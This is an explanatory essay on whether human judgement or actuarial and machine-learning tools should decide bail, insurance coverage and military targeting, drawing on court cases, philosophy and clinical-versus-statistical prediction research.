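# Human judgement or algorithm: who should make high-stakes decisions about people

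## What is being decided, and by whom

An institutional decision is one that an organisation makes about a person under its own authority. Courts set bail, insurers pay for treatment or refuse to, welfare offices grant and stop benefits, and armed forces choose whom to attack. Officials have traditionally made such decisions by judgement, which means that no written procedure fixes in advance how they assess a case. Many organisations now also use actuarial rules, which produce a decision or prediction based on how often an outcome occurred in recorded past cases. Machine-learning models are the modern form of these rules. People have argued for decades about whether judgement or actuarial rules should settle a case when someone's life or liberty depends on it, and whether combining them works better than using either alone.

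In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge at an arrested person's first hearing chooses between a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires a deposit first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the judge also received the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some of these cases. The PSA is an actuarial rule that gives each defendant a risk score for each of three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. *About the Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research) leaves the final decision to the judge, who usually also knows how strong the evidence is and whether the person has a job and a family nearby.

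When a patient leaves hospital for a nursing home, the insurer has to decide how long to keep paying. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, which sells private plans under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, over a tool named nH Predict. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a court filing that summarises both sides' cases, the patients allege that the tool estimates how much care someone needs by comparing them with earlier claimants, and that UnitedHealth makes its nurses and doctors stick to the estimate. UnitedHealth answers that physicians made the decisions. The two sides have not agreed on any facts, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The court has let the contract claims go ahead only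 on whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims.

The most serious of these decisions is a commander's approval of a strike on a particular person. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender, an Israeli military tool that uses machine learning to score Gaza residents for suspected membership of an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. The military disputes this account. In a reply to *The Guardian*, reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

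### From past cases to a score

The builder of a predictive model first chooses a target, the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. The builder then collects past cases in which that outcome is known and looks for the rule that best predicts it from facts about each person. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, expresses the result as Ŷ = f(X), where X is the recorded facts, f is the fitted rule and Ŷ is the prediction. Training a machine-learning model means trying many versions of f and keeping the one whose predictions are closest to what happened. Applying f to a new person's facts gives that person's score.

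The PSA can be calculated by hand. Researchers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions to choose nine factors related to age, criminal record, the current charge and past court attendance. Each factor earns points according to how strongly it was associated with the outcome, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out. In the scale for new arrests, given in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a prior misdemeanour conviction adds 1 point, a prior felony conviction 1, one missed court date in the past two years 1, and a prior sentence to incarceration 2. A defendant with all four therefore has 5 points before the remaining factors are counted, and a conversion table turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. The score describes how often other people with similar records were arrested again, and is calculated without examining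 this defendant's intentions.

If the published accounts are right, Lavender learns from much weaker data. Human Rights Watch connects it with a method called positive unlabelled learning, which an Israeli intelligence officer described in a 2023 presentation. The builder starts with people the military already suspects, and the algorithm searches surveillance data for others who share their characteristics. A 2021 book by the head of the same intelligence unit mentions characteristics such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant or changing phones repeatedly. Unlike a missed court date, which is a recorded event, the label the model learns from is itself a suspicion, so every score depends on earlier human judgements that may be wrong.

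### Thresholds and errors

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold and treat people above it differently from people below it. They must decide, for example, whether a 45 per cent chance of reoffending counts as a predicted offence, or whether 20 per cent is enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard this as a normative choice that cannot be derived from the data.

The table shows why, using 100 invented defendants, 25 of whom would miss their court date if the judge released them. In each row, the last two columns give the errors the court would make if it held everyone in that row and the rows above it and released the rest.

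| Score (chance of missing court) | People | Would miss court | Would attend | False positives with the line here | False negatives with the line here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 30 | 5 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 75 | 0 |

A false positive is a prediction of an outcome that does not happen, here a jailed person who would have come to court. A false negative is a failure to predict an outcome that does happen, here a released person who misses court. Lowering the line from 80 to 40 per cent, with the same model, jails eight more people who would have missed court and twelve more who would have come.

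The total number of errors is a poor guide to where to draw the line, because it ignores how bad each kind of error is. A court that draws the line at 80 per cent makes the fewest errors, 19, but releases 17 of the 25 people who would miss their hearings. Releasing everyone would be right for 75 of the 100 people, without any model. Suppose a needless detention does harm *a* and a missed hearing does harm *b*. Holding a person whose chance of missing court is *p* does less expected harm than releasing them when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*). A court that thinks a missed hearing is twice as bad as a needless detention should hold anyone above one third, so it draws the line at the 40 per cent row. If it thinks a needless detention is three times as bad as a missed hearing, it should hold only people above 75 per cent.

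The invented model is perfectly calibrated, meaning its scores match how often people would miss court. Of the 20 people with a score of 40 per cent, for example, 8 would miss court. Calibration is useful, but a model that gave all 100 people a score of 25 per cent would also be calibrated, and it couldn't tell them apart. Researchers measure how well a model tells people apart with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who would attend, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect model. The model in the table has an AUC of 0.77, which is a little high for a real tool, since six pretrial instruments scored between 0.64 and 0.73 in one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

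It also makes them look better than they are in another way. No court could fill in the third and fourth columns for the people it jails, because nobody finds out whether they would have returned to court if released. This gap is called selective labels, and it makes every comparison between judges and models harder than it appears from the arithmetic above.

Distinguishing the two errors also helps in reading claims about real systems. Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, cites press reports that Lavender produced at least 37,000 target recommendations in six weeks with an error rate of ten per cent. If one in ten of those people did not belong to an armed group, there were about 3,700 false positives. If the ten per cent is a share of everyone the tool scored, the number of false positives could be very different. Neither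 reading gives the number of fighters the tool missed.

### Three arrangements

An institution can let a person decide alone, let an algorithm decide alone, or have a person decide after seeing the algorithm's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare these three arrangements. In slides for *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) says the third is the most common and suggests that people may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable.

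Evidence about one way of making decisions with an algorithm does not carry over to another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool may predict well without predicting better than judges do. It may also beat judges on its own without improving their decisions when they use it as advice, because they can ignore it. They write the model's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded data, and the judge's as g(X, U, ε). U is what the judge notices and the data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise, such as the effect of tiredness or of a defendant's manner, which feels informative but mostly isn't. U can therefore make a judge's predictions better than the model's, while ε can make them worse, and argument alone can't settle which effect is larger.

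Technology is shifting that boundary. Most risk tools in courts still use only a few recorded facts, but 2026 models can also process free text, images and speech, so a police report or a recording of the hearing can move from U into X. Machine learning gains most on this kind of material, and Ben-Michael and colleagues included a large language model in their comparison. Even a model that processes the whole file still needs a target to predict and a threshold for acting on the prediction.

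It can be hard to find out whether a person or an algorithm is making an institution's decisions. UnitedHealth says a person decides, while its patients say an algorithm decides and the people applying it aren't allowed to depart from it. The dispute over Lavender is also about whether people or the algorithm decide. A person's signature doesn't resolve such disputes, because the person may have lacked the time or information to do anything but approve the recommendation. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

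The algorithm-alone arrangement does not remove people either. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that a purely machine decision exists, because engineers choose the type of model, someone selects and labels the training data, and staff maintain the running system. He concludes that demands for a human decision are really about when a person takes part, since some person always does.

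The choice of target, meaning what a system is trained to predict, deserves particular attention because it can look like a technical detail. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that police forces use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, although many crimes lead to no arrest. They also describe a health system that wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but trained its model on what patients had cost. Black patients had cost less than others who were equally ill, so the model underestimated their need. They add that saving money may have been the real aim, in which case the objection is to the aim itself. Thresholds raise the same issue. In Dane County, a fixed formula combines the PSA's scores with local resources and the county's tolerance for risk to recommend bail or release. In Gaza, according to the sources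 Andersin relies on, people lowered the threshold for classing someone as a Hamas operative, and police and civil defence workers came to be included. A threshold applies one view of acceptable risk to everyone the system scores, whereas a judge's view affects the defendants in that judge's courtroom.

### Two starting points

Many people start out believing that the better predictor should decide. Human officials are inconsistent and biased, and the people they misjudge suffer for it. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in the Texas county that includes Houston. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike 76 per cent of the time. Different magistrates agreed on similar cases only about 55 per cent of the time, and one pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or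 younger. A defendant's liberty therefore depended heavily on who was sitting that day. If a formula makes fewer mistakes than these officials, as formulas often have in tests against experts, then keeping the officials means jailing some people only because of a preference about who decides.

The Houston figures are strong evidence of inconsistency, though "similar" there means similar in the court's data. Manchanda and colleagues also checked by hand a sample of decisions that no good simple model of the magistrate could explain. All of them were explained by errors in the records, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked. Some of what looks like noise is therefore a magistrate responding to information missing from the data. The study does not recommend replacing judges, partly because someone has to step in when the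 data about a defendant are wrong.

Other people believe that we owe it to a person to have some decisions about them made by another person. On this view, a defendant facing jail or a patient losing care is entitled to be heard by somebody who can understand an unexpected reply, change their mind and answer for the result. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how automation can make people feel that an institution doesn't think they deserve the chance to correct a mistake or explain their circumstances. Some would go further and say that a machine's decision offends a person's dignity even when it is right, so better prediction cannot answer their objection. By the same reasoning, a tired official who signs whatever appears on the screen also fails to give the person what they are owed.

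Hiring, lending and admissions have mostly been the work of bureaucracies, with written rules, several people in defined roles, and ways to challenge the result. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan therefore think it is wrong to compare a single official with a single machine, as both camps tend to do. Bureaucratic procedures exist because individual officials are erratic, and an algorithm that takes over the work may displace these safeguards along with the officials' judgement. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) argues for studying these systems inside the organisations that run them, since a model's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. Two insurers could buy the same model and set the same threshold, and a patient might still be much safer with the one whose doctors are free to disagree with it.

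## Separating what can be predicted from what has to be judged

An institution can't sensibly choose between a person and a model until it knows what the decision involves. Most institutional decisions have three parts: forecasting what will happen under each option, weighing how bad the possible errors would be, and applying a norm, such as a statute or an insurance contract, to the case. Records of past cases are good evidence for the forecast but much weaker evidence for the other two parts. Most arguments about whether machines can judge are about those two.

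### One bail decision in three parts

Suppose a woman facing a theft charge missed a court date eight months ago. The judge can release her on her signature, release her with text reminders and a bus pass, or set cash bail that she can't afford, which would keep her in jail for three weeks. She can't miss court if she is in jail, but based on the records of similar defendants, she has a 30 per cent chance of missing it if released on her signature alone and a 20 per cent chance with the reminders and bus pass.

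To compare the options, the judge has to weight each harm. Suppose three weeks in jail counts as 10 and the cost of the reminders as 1. The table shows the expected harm of each option under two views of how bad a missed hearing is.

| Option | Chance of missing court | Expected harm if a missed hearing counts as 20 | Expected harm if it counts as 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 30% | 6 | 18 |
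| Reminders and bus pass | 20% | 5 | 13 |
| Cash bail she can't pay | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Given the same forecast, a judge who rates the harm of a missed hearing at 20 should choose the reminders, and one who rates it at 60 should choose jail. The choice changes at 45. We might learn from court records how much staff time a missed hearing wastes, or how often people lose their jobs because of three weeks in jail, but not how many missed hearings are as bad as one lost job. The table also counts jail as a harm to everyone held, including people who would have missed court, and a judge could reasonably disagree with that too.

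Suppose the law allows cash bail only if no milder condition would reasonably assure that the defendant comes to court. If the reminders meet that standard, the judge may not impose jail even if the arithmetic favours it, so the judge has to decide whether a one-in-five chance of absence is reasonable assurance. Then the woman explains that she missed the earlier date because she was in labour. Hers is now a broken-leg case, in which a rare fact outside the formula's data makes its prediction wrong, and the judge should lower the forecast. Her explanation also bears on the norm, because a court might think it unfair to hold a blameless absence against her even if people with blameless absences did miss court more often.

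The three parts overlap in practice, because choosing which errors to accept can change what a model is for. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives the example of a bank that cares more about avoiding bad loans than about assessing every borrower correctly, and so accepts a model that turns away many people who would have repaid. The split also appears in the law of war. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) reports a distinction between the "easy" problem of estimating civilian harm and the "hard" problem of deciding whether a military gain justifies it.

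### What philosophers have meant by judgement

Aristotle called good judgement about how to act *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes it from scientific knowledge because it deals with particular situations that could have been otherwise. People learn about particulars from experience, which he thinks is why the young can be good at geometry but not practically wise. In book V he applies a similar idea to law. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, so the law will give the wrong result in some cases, and a fair judge then decides as the lawmaker would have done if he had known of the case. Aristotle compares this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. A judge who disregards the woman's absence because she was giving birth is correcting the rule in this way.

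In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argues that applying any rule takes judgement, which is the ability to tell whether something falls under the rule. A second rule for applying the first would itself have to be applied, which would take either judgement or a third rule, and so on without end, so at some point a person has to see that the rule applies. Kant concludes that people can practise judgement but can't learn it as a set of instructions, and he remarks that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still go wrong in using them. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he distinguishes determining judgement, in which we place a particular case under a general rule or concept we already have, from reflecting judgement, in which we have only the particular case and must find the general concept. A judge uses determining judgement to decide whether a 20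 per cent risk meets the statute, and reflecting judgement when facing a kind of absence that no rule covers.

Kant shows that applying a rule can't always consist in consulting another rule, because that would lead to a regress. Something has to apply the rule without further instructions, and in a machine-learning model that could be the trained network. The regress therefore doesn't prove that machines can't apply rules. Kant's own remedy, practice on examples, resembles how engineers train a classifier. The regress does mean that an institution can't remove all judgement by writing a longer manual. If the manual says "reasonably assure", somebody or something still has to decide what that covers.

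Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding is calculation, which programmers can in principle hand to a computer, while choosing comes from judgement, which draws on emotion and on having lived a human life. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He held that some tasks ought not to go to a computer even if it could do them, because it does not share the human concerns at stake.

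Brian Cantwell Smith makes a related distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is skilled calculation over representations, and machines already do much of it better than people. Judgement also requires a commitment to the world those representations describe. Someone with judgement knows that a file may misdescribe the defendant, cares whether it does and takes responsibility for acting on it. Smith criticises only current methods of building AI and leaves open whether a future system could judge.

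Neither Weizenbaum nor Smith has to predict that a machine would make worse bail decisions, so a test score can't refute them. But they do have to explain what the woman loses if a machine reaches the right decision.

### Whether moral judgement can be codified

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser turned these themes into two explicit arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them, but much of the reasoning carries over to a machine that jails people. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out the first argument roughly as follows:

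1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The argument then adds that anyone who decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement, and concludes that machines should not make that decision. For the first premise, Purves and his co-authors rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer's explicit instructions could never capture the tacit knowledge people use. For the second, they rely largely on John McDowell, who argued in 1979, citing Aristotle, that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all.

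The first premise is the weak one. Danaher points out that in machine learning the programmer writes a procedure for drawing patterns from examples, and the machine uses it to find its own principles. A trained model is still a program, and so in one sense a code, but it consists of a vast number of fitted values, and nobody formulated a moral principle to produce it. McDowell objected to principles that a person could state and then apply mechanically. The argument Purves and his co-authors make works only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both premises. If it means what McDowell meant, learned models are a counterexample to the first.

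A learned model avoids the objection that nobody can write moral judgement down, but it faces the objection that nobody can read what the model has learned. That objection applies to more capable models at least as much as to simple ones. A written rule lets a defendant or her lawyer see before the hearing how the court will treat a missed court date, and object if the rule is a bad one. With a learned model, they can mostly only try cases and see what happens.

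Current language models also weaken the assumption that machines can handle only situations their designers listed in advance. A model given the woman's account of her absence can explain why childbirth matters both to the forecast and to fairness, although nobody wrote a rule about defendants in labour. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made the classic case for statistical prediction in 1954, confined it to questions with a few possible answers and left open-ended ones to clinicians (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*), but language models now answer both kinds.

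It is harder to tell whether such a model's judgements are good. A court can check a forecast about whether a released defendant will come back, because it eventually finds out whether she did, but no later event shows whether it was fair to count the absence against her. Developers can instead measure how often the model agrees with experienced judges, but that makes human judgement the standard, faults included. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a model that learns from past human judgements inherits all their limitations except inconsistency. Greater consistency has some value in a courthouse where the result depends on which judge hears the case.

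Another reply is that human officials rarely show the fine discernment McDowell describes. Simple rules using only a few cues can reproduce many bail decisions, so much of what passes for judgement in court can apparently be codified. Purves and his co-authors could answer that they are talking about what people are able to do. A magistrate who normally goes by the charge and the record can still stop when a defendant says something unexpected. I think this answer is right, but it helps the woman only if her hearing is long enough for her to mention the birth and for the magistrate to take it in.

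### Acting for the right reasons

Their second argument grants that a machine might always do what a good person would do:

1. Someone who makes a decision as grave as taking a life should make it for the right reasons, and it isn't enough that the act happens to fit those reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires a mental attitude, such as a belief combined with a desire, or regarding some fact as counting in favour of the act.
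3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons, and there is a moral objection to letting it make the decision.

The first premise rests on two examples. A racist soldier enlists so that he can kill people he hates, but only kills legitimate targets. A sociopathic soldier also obeys the laws of war, but cannot feel the force of any moral reason. Most people are uneasy about sending either of them to war, and Purves and his co-authors think we should feel the same about sending a machine. They accept that their objection could be outweighed, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes.

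An example from Danaher shows why that concession matters. He imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine without moral reasons that does so 5 per cent of the time. Preferring the soldier for his moral reasons means accepting four times as many wrongful attacks. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, adds that real soldiers don't reliably act for the right reasons either, and that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong ones may be preferable. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects both of the 2015 arguments because he finds it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them.

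Motives matter less in court than the soldier cases suggest. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge gave and seldom asks whether the judge privately cared. A defendant jailed on good legal grounds has little to complain about, even if the judge was bored. But how a decision was made also matters for a practical reason, which applies to machines without any theory of mind. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the data because doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to send them home, it would have removed the treatment that made the prediction correct.

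### Whether ethics is personal

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to moral machines on other grounds. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage interest, and Charles, who takes a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles are sensible, but Adam seems hardly to have thought about his father.

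Sparrow's explanation is that anyone competent could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for them, but Adam has to resolve his dilemma himself. If the choice turns out badly, the remorse will be his, whatever advice he took. The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it, since we listen to people whose lives show that they understand what is at stake. A machine hasn't lived such a life, and Sparrow can't make sense of the idea that a machine could feel remorse. He concludes that the designers and users of AI do all the ethics involved in it and bear the responsibility.

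This fits a son at a bedside better than it fits a judge. We want Adam's decision to be his own. But the law is supposed to be impersonal, so we don't want a bail decision to depend on the magistrate's life history, and the disagreement among Houston's magistrates looks like a fault. Sparrow also accepts that Adam can properly ask the doctors how well his father would recover, because that is an ordinary factual question. By his own account, then, an official may delegate the forecast.

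His point about responsibility is stronger. A judge who jails the woman can't excuse it by citing the score, any more than Adam can blame the app. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend this to reasons, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A court that uses a model can meet that condition as long as somebody there is prepared to defend the prediction and how it was used.

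### A good forecast of the wrong thing

The best-documented example of good predictions leading to bad decisions is the commercial algorithm, mentioned earlier, that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It automatically identified patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor said. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared the scores with how ill the patients were.

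Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses on average than white patients. The algorithm predicted future costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost less because they received less treatment for the same illnesses. Black people made up 17.7 per cent of those the algorithm automatically identified, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent without the bias.

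The mistake was to treat cost as need, which was easy to do because sicker people do tend to cost more. Neither a better forecast of cost nor a different threshold would have helped, since sicker Black patients would still have ranked below healthier white ones. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this removed more than four fifths of the bias.

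The repair also counts in favour of algorithms. The researchers could find the fault because the target was explicit, and the manufacturer could change that target for everyone at once. A thousand doctors who each confused cost with need would have been much harder to correct. Still, somebody had to ask what the programme was for, and checking the model's accuracy would not have prompted that question.

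Other tools have a similar gap between what the institution cares about and what the model predicts. These examples come from the inventory that Wang and colleagues compiled:

| Tool | What the institution cares about | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Child maltreatment | Foster placement, or repeated referrals within two years |
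| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide tool | Suicide risk | Whether someone assessed the person as high-risk |

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. A college does this if it uses machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed test score. Wang and colleagues collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles and other texts, and picked eight with serious consequences for close study. They checked each of the eight for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every example.

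The flaw closest to the three-part split is that an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring would be wasted if the student is leaving to move to another city. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. For example, a high bail amount can make reoffending more likely. Several other flaws concern accuracy. Some places that use the Public Safety Assessment have a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of that in its training data, so its thresholds lead courts to hold too many people. The health-care company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. People also adapt to a score. One proposal would have given kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant, which would have rewarded patients for letting their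 kidneys fail while they were young.

The remaining flaws concern the choice of what to predict, unequal errors between groups, and the cost of a proper appeals process, which reduces the savings expected from automation. Wang and colleagues argue that technical repairs can't remove these problems without giving up what made the approach attractive. They therefore want institutions to treat such systems as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and offer 27 questions for the developer to answer. Where a resource is scarce and nobody can predict well who will benefit, they suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

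One reply is that some decisions do depend mainly on a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a prediction because carrying it doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this. Bail comes fairly close if the only options are release and jail, because the main unknown is what the defendant would do if released. That changes once reminders are an option, because the judge then needs to know how much they would change the defendant's behaviour. So the umbrella argument is strongest when an institution has already ruled out more helpful options.

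A more damaging reply is that many of the seven flaws affect human officials too. Judges also learn about crime through arrests and find it hard to predict what people will do. A calibrated model provably can't have equal false positive rates for two groups with different rates of the outcome unless it predicts perfectly, and the same is true of a judge's calibrated estimates. Recht recalls that Ernest Burgess, who built a parole formula in the 1920s, wanted to make the case for a more liberal parole system and thought a formula could be fairer and less political than the existing decisions. Finding a flaw in all eight tools doesn't show that it is larger than the same flaw in the people they replace. Wang and colleagues have only partial or circumstantial evidence for each of the seven flaws in Velogica, a life-insurance tool, and they attribute this partly to companies' secrecy.

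Wang and colleagues put the burden of proof on the institution, because one that jails people or refuses them care is exercising power over them and should have to justify how it does so. That seems right, but it applies to decisions made by an unaided magistrate as much as to those made with a model, and Wang and colleagues accept that a system's legitimacy depends partly on the available alternatives. All four later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which treats predictive systems as interventions in the institutions that use them. For bail, this would mean comparing what happens to defendants when judges have the score, when they don't, and when the court spends the money on court-date reminders instead.

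## Comparing experts with formulas on the same information

Researchers can compare people with formulas most directly on their forecasts, by giving both the same facts about past cases and counting how often each was right. The first such test concerned parole, the early release of a prisoner under supervision. In 1926 prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape, and police who searched his office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. Stevenson and Cox (2026) describe in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* how the governor then appointed experts to examine the parole system. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, tried to predict which men would break the terms of their release.

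### The Illinois parole score

Burgess used the files of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three institutions, to classify each man on 21 factors, such as offence, criminal record and work history. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how Burgess turned these factors into a score. At Joliet prison, 28.4 per cent of the men violated parole. The rate was 12.2 per cent for men who had worked regularly, 24.3 for irregular workers, 30.3 for casual workers and 44.4 for men with no work record. Regular and irregular workers violated parole less often than the prison's average, so they got one point each and the others got none. Burgess scored the other factors the same way and added up the points. Of the 68 Joliet men with 16 points or more, 1.5 per cent violated parole, compared with 76 per cent of the 25 men with two to four points.

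Prison psychiatrists had also made predictions, sorting men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives these figures for two of them:

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score (ten points or more predicts success) | 86% | 51% |

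Grove and Meehl (1996) give a slightly different account in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They count three psychiatrists and report that they were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the psychiatrists had an advantage because they could decline to predict the hard cases, while the score covered everyone.

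Still, dividing the men at ten points was only slightly more accurate than predicting that every man would succeed. The groups in Vold's table add up to 603 Joliet men with ten points or more, of whom 83 violated parole, and 397 with fewer, of whom 202 did. The score was therefore correct for 722 of the 1,000 men, and predicting success for everyone would have been correct for 715. The score was much better at ranking the men than at dividing them at ten points. About 76 of the 110 men with six points or fewer violated parole, so a board that refused parole only to this group would have made fewer mistakes in total.

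Vold lists other weaknesses. Official files miss violations nobody detected. One factor, "social type", offered categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and drunkard. The same man could be all three, so two clerks might well have scored him differently. Burgess also tested the score on the men he had used to build it, which usually makes a formula look more accurate than it is. Grove and Meehl think this mattered little because he had so many cases and did not fine-tune the weights. The files also had the problem of selective labels, since they covered only men the board had released.

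### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl generalised the question behind scattered studies like this one. He asked whether an actuarial rule or a clinician's judgement forecasts an outcome more accurately when there are few possible outcomes and a fixed body of data about each case. He used "clinical judgement" to mean any conclusion that a specialist reaches informally, in their head.

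Meehl separated the kind of data from the method of combining them. A psychiatrist's impression of a patient can go into a formula as a rating, so experts and formulas can be compared on how well they combine the same information. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which a researcher named Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 items, many of them psychiatric interpretations, including whether the patient had what Freudians called an anal-erotic or an oral-erotic character. Across 343 patients, the published percentages work out at about 81 per cent correct for the scale and 45 per cent for the psychiatric staff, even though the staff probably knew their own forecasts when they later rated the outcomes.

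Experts did not do much better when they had more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men. By 1954 there were about 20 such studies. Meehl scored one of them as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction changed it to a tie.

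### Wins, ties and losses since 1954

Many psychologists disliked Meehl's conclusion and ran further tests. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour, with outcomes ranging from diagnoses to parole violations. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. Their strictest sample contained 48 comparisons, and Recht gives the results.

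| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the first row, a method won only if it was ahead by a margin that might matter in practice, such as 60 per cent correct against 50. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate in the first meta-analysis and 13 per cent in the second. Grove and Meehl add that no study gave the formula more information than the expert, and that the expert had more in most of them. More experience and training made little or no difference to how well experts did against the formula. The eight studies that experts won had no profession or subject in common, so they are not evidence that experts reliably do better in a particular field.

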